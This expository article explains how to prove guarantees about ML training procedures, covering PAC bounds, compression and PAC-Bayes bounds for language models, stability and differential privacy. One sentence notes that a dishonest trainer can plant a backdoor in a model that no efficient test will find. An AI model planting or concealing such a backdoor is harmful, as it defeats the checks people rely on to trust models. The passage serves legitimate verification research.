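# Proving properties of training procedures instead of trained models

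## What it means to prove something about a training procedure

A training procedure, or learner, is a program that takes data, settings and a random seed and returns a machine learning model. Proving a property of a training procedure means showing mathematically, before anyone runs it, that the models it returns will have that property, either in every run or in all but a stated fraction of runs. In most work on proof in machine learning, engineers instead train a model, freeze it and then check it. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, surveyed the formal methods (mathematical techniques for establishing that software is correct) then available and found that the large majority verify trained networks. The few that addressed training aimed only to make models robust to small changes in their inputs.

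### From data to weights

Training starts from a dataset S, a list of examples that each pair an input with its correct output, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it. Theorists usually assume that the examples are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution, and that the cases the model is later used on come from the same distribution. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A loss function gives each prediction a score that is higher for worse mistakes, and training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the dataset small.

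Neural networks, the formulas behind most current AI, reach such weights by gradient descent. The gradient is, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The procedure moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a model has one weight θ and predicts θ·x. The only example is x = 2 with correct output 6, and the loss is the squared error. At θ = 1, the prediction is 2, the loss is 16, and the gradient is −16. With a step size (learning rate) of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Further steps bring θ close to 3. In practice, the procedure estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is why it is usually called stochastic gradient descent. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes the same loop in language models,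 in which a model starts with random parameters and then, trillions of times, tries to predict the next word of a text and is slightly corrected.

A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Changing the seed changes the final weights, because a large network has many different weight settings with low loss, and small early differences decide which of them a run approaches. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated this effect by copying a network partway through training, altering one copy slightly and training both on identical batches. Altering a single weight early in training sent the copies to different solutions, but the same alteration later did not. Even with a fixed seed, a run may not be repeatable, because the hardware can introduce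 randomness.

Checking one model establishes little for certain about another trained with a different seed, and how much their behaviour differs depends on what is measured. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size and the same code and settings throughout. Accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two outlier runs at the largest size. But on individual multiple-choice answers, models that differed only in their seed had an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement may shrink with scale. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) finds that the predictions of larger models converge again late in training, while those of smaller models never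 do. Seeds also affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on the same data with the same settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

### Two kinds of claim

A trained artifact is one fixed set of weights. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the standard form of a claim about an artifact: for all x in X, ψ(f(x)). Here f is the network, X is a region of possible inputs and ψ is the specification, the mathematical property that the output should have. The most widely studied example is local robustness, where X contains every image within a small distance of one photograph and ψ requires the correct label. A procedure-level guarantee replaces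 the network with the training program A and lets the data and the seed vary.

| | Artifact claim | Procedure-level guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the proof | One network f with fixed weights | The program A, which returns the model A(S) |
| What the proof ranges over | Every input x in a region X | Every dataset S and seed, or all but a fraction δ of them |
| Form | For all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds | For all S and all seeds, A(S) satisfies P; or A(S) satisfies P with probability at least 1−δ |
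| After retraining | Someone has to verify the new weights | The guarantee still applies if its assumptions do |

The property P may itself be a statement about every input in a region. The guarantee then includes such a statement for each model that training could return. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly distinguishes "a posteriori" provability, in which engineers verify the model after training, from "a priori" provability, in which they turn the desired property into a design constraint. In the a priori case, they must prove both that the algorithm obeys the constraint and that the constraint implies the property.

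Both kinds of proof depend on soundness. A method is sound if it never confirms a false property, and complete if it confirms every true one. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement of all formal methods. Tools are often incomplete because, by Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether it is correct.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate a sound but incomplete method with a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let a network compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂. Since z equals 2x₁, it stays between −2 and 2. A verifier that saves computation by tracking only the range of each quantity computes that y₁ and y₂ both lie between −2 and 2. It does not track how they are related, so it gives a correct but loose range for z of −4 to 4. It therefore returns "unknown" when checking whether z stays below 3, although the answer is yes. It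 cannot, however, wrongly confirm that z stays below 1.

### Four forms of guarantee

Procedure-level guarantees differ in which runs they cover, and a very simple learner can illustrate this. In *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2021) imagine a scientist who has the protein levels from n patients' blood tests, along with their correct diagnoses. Patients whose level is at or below some unknown threshold t have a disease, and all others are healthy. The learner returns the largest level among the sick patients, or 0 if the sample contains none, and this number, t̂, becomes the cut-off for future patients. If the sick patients have levels 2, 5 and 7 and the healthy ones 9 and 12, the learner returns 7. It uses no random seed, so runs can differ only in their data.

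The strictest form of guarantee covers every run. For this learner, t̂ never exceeds t, because every sick patient's level is at most t and the learner returns one of those levels or 0. This holds for any number of patients and however the sample was collected, even if every patient came from a single ward. The rule therefore never diagnoses a healthy person as sick. It may still miss many sick people, those with levels between t̂ and t, and no guarantee for every sample could put a useful limit on their number, because the scientist might by bad luck sample only patients with very low levels.

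A guarantee for most samples can limit it. The usual kind is a PAC guarantee (for "probably approximately correct"): with probability at least 1−δ over the random choice of training sample, the error rate on new cases is at most ε. The proof for the blood test is short. If at most a fraction ε of the population is sick, the error rate cannot exceed ε, since the rule errs only on sick people. Otherwise, mark off the slice of levels just below t that contains a fraction ε of the population. One training patient in that slice is enough, because t̂ then lies in the slice too and the gap between t̂ and t holds at most ε of the population. Each patient misses the slice with probability 1−ε, so all n miss it with probability (1−ε)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

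n ≥ ln δ / ln(1−ε).

For an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, 29 patients are enough. (Populations in which many people share exactly the same level need a more careful choice of slice, which Tassarotti and colleagues provide in a proof checked by the software Lean.) The scientist cannot tell from the theorem whether her own 29 patients are among the unlucky 5% of samples.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses guarantees that cover every dataset near the given one. "Near" can mean that some examples have shifted slightly, that a few have been removed, or that an adversary has replaced a few. For the five patients above, if each measurement may be off by 0.5, the cut-off lies between 6.5 and 7.5. If one patient withdraws, it is 7 or 5. If an adversary may replace one patient and invent the diagnosis, the cut-off has no upper limit, because a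 single "sick" patient with a level of 1,000 moves it to 1,000. These bounds don't assume random sampling, so they don't guarantee anything about accuracy for future patients.

An asymptotic guarantee describes what happens as data or computation grows without limit. For any ε above zero, (1−ε)ⁿ shrinks to zero as n grows, so the chance of an error rate above ε does too. This guarantee is weak on its own, because a learner that returned 0 for every sample of fewer than a billion patients, and followed the rule above only after that, would also satisfy it. For the threshold learner, the formula for n adds a finite sample size that is sufficient. Even in the limit, however, the learned cut-off t̂ need not approach t. If t is 8 and nobody in the population has a level above 7 but no higher than 8, t̂ never exceeds 7, while the error rate still goes to zero.

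### Why researchers want such proofs

A guarantee about a training procedure carries over to retrained versions of a model and to models that nobody has built yet, whereas a claim about one trained model stops applying once someone retrains it. In his talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai applied this idea to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He proposed running a whole training process in many simulated environments, each with its own data and its own test for failure. If the process runs in enough environments drawn from one distribution and fails in none of them, then with high probability it will seldom fail in new environments from that distribution. Kalai acknowledges that the difficulty is choosing a distribution from which the real world could plausibly have been drawn.

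Training code is also much smaller than the models it produces. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, describes a complete ChatGPT-style system by the programmer Andrej Karpathy in around 8,000 lines, including the training code and web interface. Large language models have billions or even trillions of weights. But proofs about short code can still be long, since most of what a model does comes from its data. The essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* argues that even a fairly short algorithm for intelligence would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. This is a strong objection to predicting a model's behaviour from the source code alone, but a weaker one to proofs that don't depend on the finished model's internals. The PAC argument above uses only the facts that t̂ is at most t and at least as large as every positive example, so it holds for any other learner that meets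 both conditions.

Large networks are also hard to verify directly. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, deciding robustness is NP-complete, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case. Memory is another limit, since the weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes before verification starts. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an image classifier with 138 million weights as the largest network in the contest. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to verify. The two in the contest's dedicated transformer benchmark have only about 70,000 weights each, because its proposers deliberately made them shallow and narrow.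 Some faults may escape inspection altogether, since cryptographers have shown that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the finished model will find.

### What the proofs assume

These advantages depend on assumptions about data, code and hardware. The figure of 29 patients does not hold if the hospital starts treating a different population, if whole families enter the sample together, or if the disease has no clean threshold.

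The code that runs may also differ from the algorithm in the theorem. Tassarotti and colleagues observe that the vast majority of proofs in machine learning theory are pencil-and-paper arguments about idealized algorithms, which leaves considerable room for error when engineers implement them. Urban and Miné identify the scripts that gather and clean data as the most fragile part of the pipeline, because programmers tend to treat them as throwaway code and test them poorly. In aviation, where formal methods are well established, a proof about source code does not count for the compiled program unless the compilation process is also certified.

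Computers round numbers, but most proofs assume exact real arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues report that a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property can change from valid to invalid depending on the numerical details of how the network runs. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by verifying the floating-point code itself, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the upper limit for current software verifiers at networks of 64 to 512 neurons. Training repeats the rounding at every step, and experiments by Kwok and colleagues suggest that small early discrepancies can grow.

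A reader can identify most of these conditions by asking what varies, what stays fixed, and which property the proof establishes. Sosnin and colleagues let the dataset vary and fix the order of the examples, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate. Their certificates therefore cover a tampered dataset but not a rerun with a new seed, and in the fine-tuning experiment, changing only the seed moved the harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82. The property needs as much scrutiny as the range of runs, because a guarantee can always hold and still be of little use. For example, the threshold learner never returns a value above t on any correctly labelled dataset, but neither does a program that ignores its data and always returns 0.

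## Generalization bounds that hold for any learner

A generalization bound limits the generalization gap, the difference between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss on new data from the same source. The most general bounds hold for every learner that picks its model from a given set, because their proofs don't depend on how it picks. For large neural networks, however, the classical bounds are so loose that they rule out no possible gap, and much of the research since 2017 has aimed to tighten them.

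### PAC learning and the finite-class bound

Leslie Valiant introduced PAC learning in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Let H be the hypothesis class, the set of models the learner could return. A learner PAC-learns H if, for any ε and δ above zero, some number m of independent examples is enough for the PAC guarantee described earlier. The same m must work for every distribution of inputs and every correct rule in H. Valiant also required the learner to run in reasonable (polynomial) time. The blood-test learner meets this definition, but the proof relied on facts about the number it returns, which a more general proof doesn't need.

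It starts with a single hypothesis h, fixed before anyone collects data, whose loss on each example lies between 0 and 1. Write L(h) for its true average loss and L̂(h) for its average loss on the m training examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, gives

P(L(h) − L̂(h) > ε) ≤ e^(−2mε²).

With 1,000 examples, the chance that the true error rate of h is more than 5 percentage points above the measured one is at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%.

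A learner picks its hypothesis after seeing the data, and then this inequality no longer applies. If 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads, although the chance for any particular person is below 0.1%. Picking the hypothesis with the lowest training loss is like picking the person with the most heads and concluding that their coin is biased. The union bound corrects for this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that any hypothesis in H has a gap above ε is at most |H|·e^(−2mε²), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

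ε = √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

With probability at least 1−δ, every hypothesis in H has a true loss at most ε above its training loss, including whichever one the learner returns. If the blood test allows only 100 possible cut-offs, ε is about 6% for 1,000 patients and δ = 5%.

Nothing in the derivation depends on the learner. The bound holds for gradient descent with any seed, for a buggy optimizer, and even for an adversary who looks at the training sample and returns the hypothesis with the largest gap between training and true loss. The bound is weak because it has to be large enough to cover that adversary. It also limits only the gap, so a learner that fits its training data badly can still have a high error rate. A PAC guarantee needs one fact about the learner, that it finds a hypothesis with low training loss. If it finds the hypothesis with the lowest training loss in H, that hypothesis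 has a true loss within 2ε of the best in H (with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), because the bound must then hold in both directions).

Now take a network with one million weights of 16 bits each. It has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 11.1 million. With one million training examples,

ε ≈ √(11.1 million / 2 million) ≈ 2.35.

The true error rate is therefore at most 235 percentage points above the training error rate. This bound is uninformative because two error rates can never differ by more than 100 percentage points. Storing the weights in 8 bits lowers ε only to 1.67. Lowering ε to 0.1 with 16-bit weights would take about 555 million examples.

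### Classes too large to count

If the cut-off in the blood test can be any real number, H is infinite and the formula gives no bound. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this problem in 1971 by counting patterns of answers instead of hypotheses. On m patients with different protein levels, all the possible cut-offs produce only m+1 patterns of diagnoses, because moving the cut-off within the gap between two neighbouring levels changes nobody's diagnosis.

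The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs. The blood test counts patients at or below the cut-off as sick, so if two patients have different levels, no cut-off labels the one with the higher level sick and the other healthy. The VC dimension is 3 for straight lines that divide a plane. If the VC dimension is d, the hypotheses produce at most (em/d)^d patterns on m points when m is at least d. For large m, this is far fewer than the 2^m possible patterns. The proof of the generalization bound compares the training sample with a second, imaginary sample, so only patterns on 2m points matter. Up to constants, d·ln(m/d) then replaces ln|H|. For yes-or-no classification, a class is PAC-learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, apart from measurability conditions that matter mainly for machine-checked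 proofs.

This helps little with deep networks, whose VC dimension grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) argues that classical bounds are vacuous for language models largely because the models have so many parameters. Small classes can have the same problem when data are scarce. A prompt of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 involves no weights, but with 100 examples and δ = 5%, the finite-class formula still gives an ε of 1.05.

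Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit noise on the actual sample. Each of the n examples gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is the highest correlation between the signs and the values of any function in the class, averaged over all possible signs and samples. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2026) proves the resulting bound in the proof assistant Lean. If every function in the class has absolute value at most b, then with probability at least 1−δ the gap for every function is at most 2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), where R is the Rademacher complexity.

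In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary neural networks on standard image datasets whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When a class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on a sample, R is at least 1/2 for the error rate, so the bound is at least 100%. Yet the same architectures did well on new images after training on the real labels. A bound that depends only on the class of networks and the inputs is the same for both runs, so it cannot explain why only one generalized.

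### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The union bound above divides the allowed failure probability δ equally among all hypotheses, but the proof works just as well with an unequal division. Before seeing the data, choose a weight P(h) for each hypothesis so that the weights add up to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of δ·P(h). With probability at least 1−δ, every h in H then satisfies

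L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The weights P are called the prior. Equal weights give the earlier formula, while a good advance guess at which hypotheses the learner is likely to return gives those hypotheses a much smaller penalty. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) answers the random-label objection by arguing that although networks can fit random labels, they are biased toward correct ones, and a prior can reflect that bias.

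One way to choose the prior is by compression, using a fixed code that describes each model in bits, with no model's description being the beginning of another's. If C(h) is the length of the description of h, the values 2^(−C(h)) add up to at most 1, so they can serve as P(h), and ln(1/P(h)) becomes C(h)·ln 2. If the million-weight network above compresses to 20,000 bits, its ε falls from 2.35 to about 0.08. A network that has memorized a million random labels has no such short description, so its ε stays large. The bound applies to the compressed network, so any accuracy lost in compression weakens the bound.

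PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, extends the idea from single models to distributions over models. The learner returns a distribution Q, and the system draws a model at random from Q whenever it makes a prediction. In the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use, for losses between 0 and 1 and n examples, the average true loss under Q exceeds the average training loss by at most

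√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. The prior P and δ must be fixed before the data are seen, but Q can depend on the data in any way.

Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017 to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained networks to sort handwritten digits into two groups, put a distribution around the trained weights and adjusted it to make the bound as small as possible. Their best bound on the error rate was about 16%, while the measured rate was about 3%. Zhou and colleagues followed in 2018 with compression bounds for networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset.

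### Bounds for language models

Text causes two further difficulties. First, the usual loss for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, has no upper limit. Lotfi and colleagues cap the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. Second, the tokens in a document depend on each other, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires independence. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues handled this by treating each whole document as one example, and they obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including some with over 800 million weights. But models have far more weights than there are documents, so the method needed extreme compression, and the compressed models generated ungrammatical text.

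Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, which are far more numerous. Their proof compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text, so the tokens don't have to be independent. They bounded how often the top guess for the next token is wrong in published versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to 2 bits. The bound was 47.5% for the 7-billion-weight model and 58.3% for the 70-billion-weight one. The larger model fits the data better but takes more bits to describe. At 2 bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens, the compression formula gives a penalty of about 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger.

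The switch to tokens also changed what the bound covers. It limits the expected loss when each next token is redrawn but the preceding text still comes from the training data, so it doesn't cover new contexts, including those in new documents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this quantity is still informative because many different tokens could plausibly follow most contexts. In their tests on GPT-2 models, an estimate of it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this relationship.

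Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. When it varies little, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the description length per token instead of its square root. They studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. In their example with 3 bits per weight, the gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, and uniform guessing would give about 11. Other methods have given bounds only slightly better than guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), which counts a model's active features instead of its weights, gives a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, against 15.62 for guessing.

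Even after rounding, a description of the weights grows with the size of the network. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training run instead. Two copies of a network, a teacher and a student, start out identical, and the teacher trains on real text. At each step the student generates candidate batches of text using a random number generator with a known seed. A selection rule picks one batch so that, overall, the picks follow the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on it. Anyone who knows the starting network, the seed and the list of picks can rebuild the student exactly, so the list is a complete description of it. Recording each pick takes roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is very little when the two nearly agree. Finding the picks could take an impractically long time, but the bound needs only the length of the list, which is easy to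 compute.

For a model with 247 million weights that predicts text one character at a time, this method limits the gap to 0.26 nats per character. Qiu and colleagues also computed bounds for models of up to about a billion weights trained on web text. These bounds were tighter than those from an idealized version of the previous best method, and they improved as the models grew. But the bounds hold for the student, which learned from selected synthetic text, not for the teacher, which trained on the real data.

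All of these results concern next-token prediction. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bounded the share of new problems that a model solves, which is closer to what users care about. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on tasks such as mathematics and programming where a program can check the answer. They first trained a large add-on to the model and then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny add-on consists of 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. They had tried ten numbers of levels, so they added 4 bits to the description to account for that choice.

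For mathematics, the description was 7,726 bits long. With 456,285 training questions, the main term of the bound is about 7.7 percentage points. Across four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The guarantee applies only to new problems from the same distribution. The 4 billion original weights add nothing to the description because they were fixed beforehand. Leaving them out requires the original model to be independent of the training questions. If its pretraining data contained some of those questions, the prior would depend on the sample and the proof would not apply.

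| Work | Model | Quantity bounded | Guarantee | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2-7B, 2-bit weights | Wrong top guesses for the next token | At most 47.5% | 99.99% for random guessing |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024 | LLaMA2-70B, 2-bit weights | Same | At most 58.3% | 99.99% for random guessing |
| Finzi and colleagues | Worked example, 3-bit weights | Gap per token | About 1.8 nats | Training loss of about 2 nats |
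| Qiu and colleagues | 247 million weights | Gap per character | 0.26 nats | 4.56 nats is the loss of random guessing |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B with a tiny add-on | Accuracy on new problems | 6–11 points below measured accuracy | 9–51 points above the original model |

### Can uniform convergence explain deep learning?

Most of the bounds above rely on uniform convergence, meaning the gap is small for all the hypotheses in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter argued against this approach in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019). Suppose gradient descent learns a classifier h from a sample S, and h is right on almost all new inputs. In their examples, one can construct from S a second sample S′ that is just as likely to occur, but on which h is almost always wrong. A uniform bound must hold for nearly every sample and every hypothesis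 the learner might return, including h on S′. The gap there is close to 100%, so the bound must be at least that large, even though the gap on S is close to zero. Narrowing the class to hypotheses that gradient descent actually returns doesn't help, and neither does using a prior if the bound holds in both directions.

One reply is to apply uniform convergence to a different model. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) studies an example inspired by this one. It replaces the learned classifier with a surrogate, a related predictor from a class where uniform convergence holds, and bounds the difference between the two.

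The language-model results are a more practical reply. Their proofs use union bounds over whole classes and still give non-vacuous values, so Nagarajan and Kolter's examples can't be typical of every trained network. But these values apply to rounded, distilled or otherwise modified models, a limitation Nagarajan and Kolter had already noted in earlier successes. A non-vacuous bound also falls short of an explanation. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument gives evidence that trained models have low complexity but doesn't explain why. The objection therefore seems stronger against using uniform convergence to explain deep learning than against using it to obtain guarantees.

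### Certifying a model through a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues apply the surrogate idea to any classifier without modifying it. Let f be the network of interest and h a simpler model that already has a good bound. Whenever f is wrong, either h is also wrong or the two disagree, so the error rate of f is at most the error rate of h plus the rate at which they disagree. The disagreement rate can be measured on fresh, unlabeled inputs from the same source, and a standard binomial calculation turns the measured rate into an upper limit on the true one.

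They tested the method on a network that classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with a measured error rate of 5.8%. The method guaranteed an error rate of at most 35.1% with a compressed surrogate, 28.1% with a PAC-Bayes surrogate and 17.4% with a surrogate trained on a random part of the data. An older bound based on the size of the weights gave a 22-digit figure. For GPT-2 on product reviews, the method guaranteed a loss of at most 0.152, compared with a measured loss of 0.010 and a maximum possible loss of 0.18.

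The best CIFAR-10 figure depends little on learning theory, because the bound on that surrogate comes from testing it on labelled examples it had not trained on. With 10,000 fresh labelled images, one could test f itself, and Hoeffding's inequality would bound its error rate below about 7.4% with the same 99% confidence. The method is therefore most useful when fresh inputs are plentiful but correct labels are hard to get.

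*Bound to Disagree* makes no assumptions about how f was produced, but its theorem fixes f before drawing the fresh inputs, so the resulting bound describes one finished model. The finite-class bound isn't specific to one trained model, since anyone can compute ε before training starts. Compression bounds are in between because the theorem covers every model that training could return, but the size of the penalty depends on how well the returned model compresses.

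A developer can remove that dependence by limiting the description length in advance. In Zhu and colleagues' set-up, a simple code with three bits per number describes any add-on in 12,036 bits. For the 456,285 mathematics questions, the main term of the bound is then about 9.6 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the add-on they obtained. The higher figure holds for every seed and every training method that produces an add-on of this form. The surrogate method gives no such figure in advance, because a retrained network might disagree with the surrogate more often, so someone would have to measure the disagreement again.

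## Limiting how much one example can change the result

Unlike the finite-class bound, stability arguments depend on how the learner works. They show that replacing one training example hardly changes the model the procedure returns. A model that barely depends on any single example can't have memorized that example, so it should do about as well on new data as on its training data. Differential privacy is a stricter version of the same idea, and Google has used it to train a language model with a billion weights.

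### Uniform stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, adapted it to learners with a random seed. Let S and S′ be any two datasets of n examples that differ in only one of them, let z be any further example, and let f be the loss. The learner A is ε-uniformly stable if

E[f(A(S); z)] − E[f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε,

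where the averages are over the seed. Consider a learner that returns the average of n numbers between 0 and 1, with the distance from that average to a new number as its loss. Replacing one number moves the average by at most 1/n, so ε is 1/n.

The blood-test learner is not stable in this sense. If the sick patients have levels 2, 5 and 7, replacing the 7 with another 5 lowers the cut-off from 7 to 5. The rule then misses a sick patient with a level of 6, so the loss on that patient rises from 0 to 1. The same can happen in a sample of any size, so ε is 1. The PAC proof shows that this learner still generalizes, so stability, though sufficient for generalization, is not necessary.

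If replacing one training example changes the trained model's loss on any example by at most ε, then the expected generalization gap is at most ε. To see why, let S be a training sample, let z′ be a fresh example from the same distribution, and let S′ be S with its i-th example replaced by z′. The loss of A(S) on z′ is a loss on new data, while the loss of A(S′) on z′ is a training loss, because S′ contains z′. On average, that training loss equals the loss of A(S) on its own i-th example, since both examples come from the same distribution and swapping their names doesn't change the expected loss. The two losses on z′ differ by at most ε because S and S′ differ in only one example. Averaging over i gives the bound on the expected gap. Unlike a PAC guarantee, this bound applies to the average over samples, so the gap can still be large for an occasional sample.

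### Gradient descent on convex losses

Hardt and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent is stable when the loss, as a function of the weights, meets three conditions. It must be convex, meaning it never dips below any of its tangents. Its gradient must never be longer than a fixed number L. It must also be β-smooth, meaning that moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most β times that distance.

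Suppose we run the procedure on S and on S′ with the same starting weights and the same random choices, using one example per step and step size αₜ at step t. The distance dₜ between the two sets of weights starts at zero.

With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw an example that S and S′ share. For a convex, β-smooth loss and a step size of at most 2/β, a step on a shared example never moves the two runs further apart. In the one-weight model from the first section, with loss (2θ − 6)² and β = 8, a step of size 0.05 moves θ = 1 to 1.8 and θ = 2 to 2.4, so the distance shrinks from 1 to 0.6. A step size above 0.25 would overshoot the minimum and push the runs further apart.

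With probability 1/n, the runs draw the example that differs. Each then moves by at most αₜL, possibly in opposite directions, so the distance grows by at most 2αₜL. Together the two cases give

E[dₜ₊₁] ≤ E[dₜ] + 2αₜL/n.

Adding this up over T steps bounds the final distance. Since the loss changes by at most L times the distance between the weights,

ε ≤ (2L²/n) · (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T).

The bound does not depend on the number of weights. With L = 1 and a constant step size of 0.001, ten passes over a dataset of any size give an expected gap of at most 0.02, and twenty passes give at most 0.04. If the loss also curves upward by at least γ everywhere, the bound becomes 2L²/(γn), however long training lasts.

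### What breaks for neural networks

The loss of a neural network isn't convex. Where it curves downward, as on a ridge, training can move two nearby copies in opposite directions. The proof then shows only that a step on a shared example multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 + αβ. If αβ is 0.01, this bound allows the distance to grow by a factor of about 10⁴³ over 10,000 steps.

Hardt and colleagues partly repaired the argument by noting that the two runs are identical until they first draw the differing example, which usually takes many steps. They also required the step size at step t to be at most c/t, so that the steps are already small when the runs begin to separate. The bound then grows like T^(βc/(βc+1))/n, or √T/n when βc = 1. But a step size of c/t falls to a thousandth of its initial value by step 1,000, far faster than engineers normally reduce it for large networks.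 Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, report that analytic stability bounds are vacuous even for small networks. They instead compute the reachable weights, as a later section explains.

A better proof could not close the whole gap. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that ordinary training can fit a network to random labels. With ten classes, such a network has a training error near zero but an error of about 90% on new data. Uniform stability covers every dataset, including randomly labelled ones, so ε for this training procedure must be about 0.9 or more, which makes the guarantee useless even when the labels are real. A useful guarantee must either take account of the actual dataset or, like differential privacy, change the training procedure so that it cannot memorize.

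### Differential privacy

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 for publishing statistics about sensitive data. A randomized procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two adjacent datasets D and D′ and any set O of possible results,

P(A(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ O) + δ.

This ε is a privacy parameter, not an error rate. In machine learning, O might be the set of all models that complete a certain person's name with their phone number. The definition limits how much the probability of any set of models can change, whereas uniform stability limits only changes in average loss.

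Adjacent datasets differ in one example, but definitions of that difference vary. The example may be added or removed, replaced with another, or "zeroed out", which means replaced with a blank that has no effect on training. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) explains that a replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, so protecting against it takes roughly twice as much noise.

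With δ = 0, called pure differential privacy, ε = 2 means that changing one example can make an outcome at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely. This also limits how well an attacker can work out whose data a model was trained on. If the attacker's test wrongly identifies 1% of the people who were not in the dataset, it can correctly identify at most 7.4% of those who were. A positive δ adds a small allowance for failure. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) points out that a procedure could publish the whole database with probability δ and still meet the definition. So δ should be smaller than 1 divided by the number of examples.

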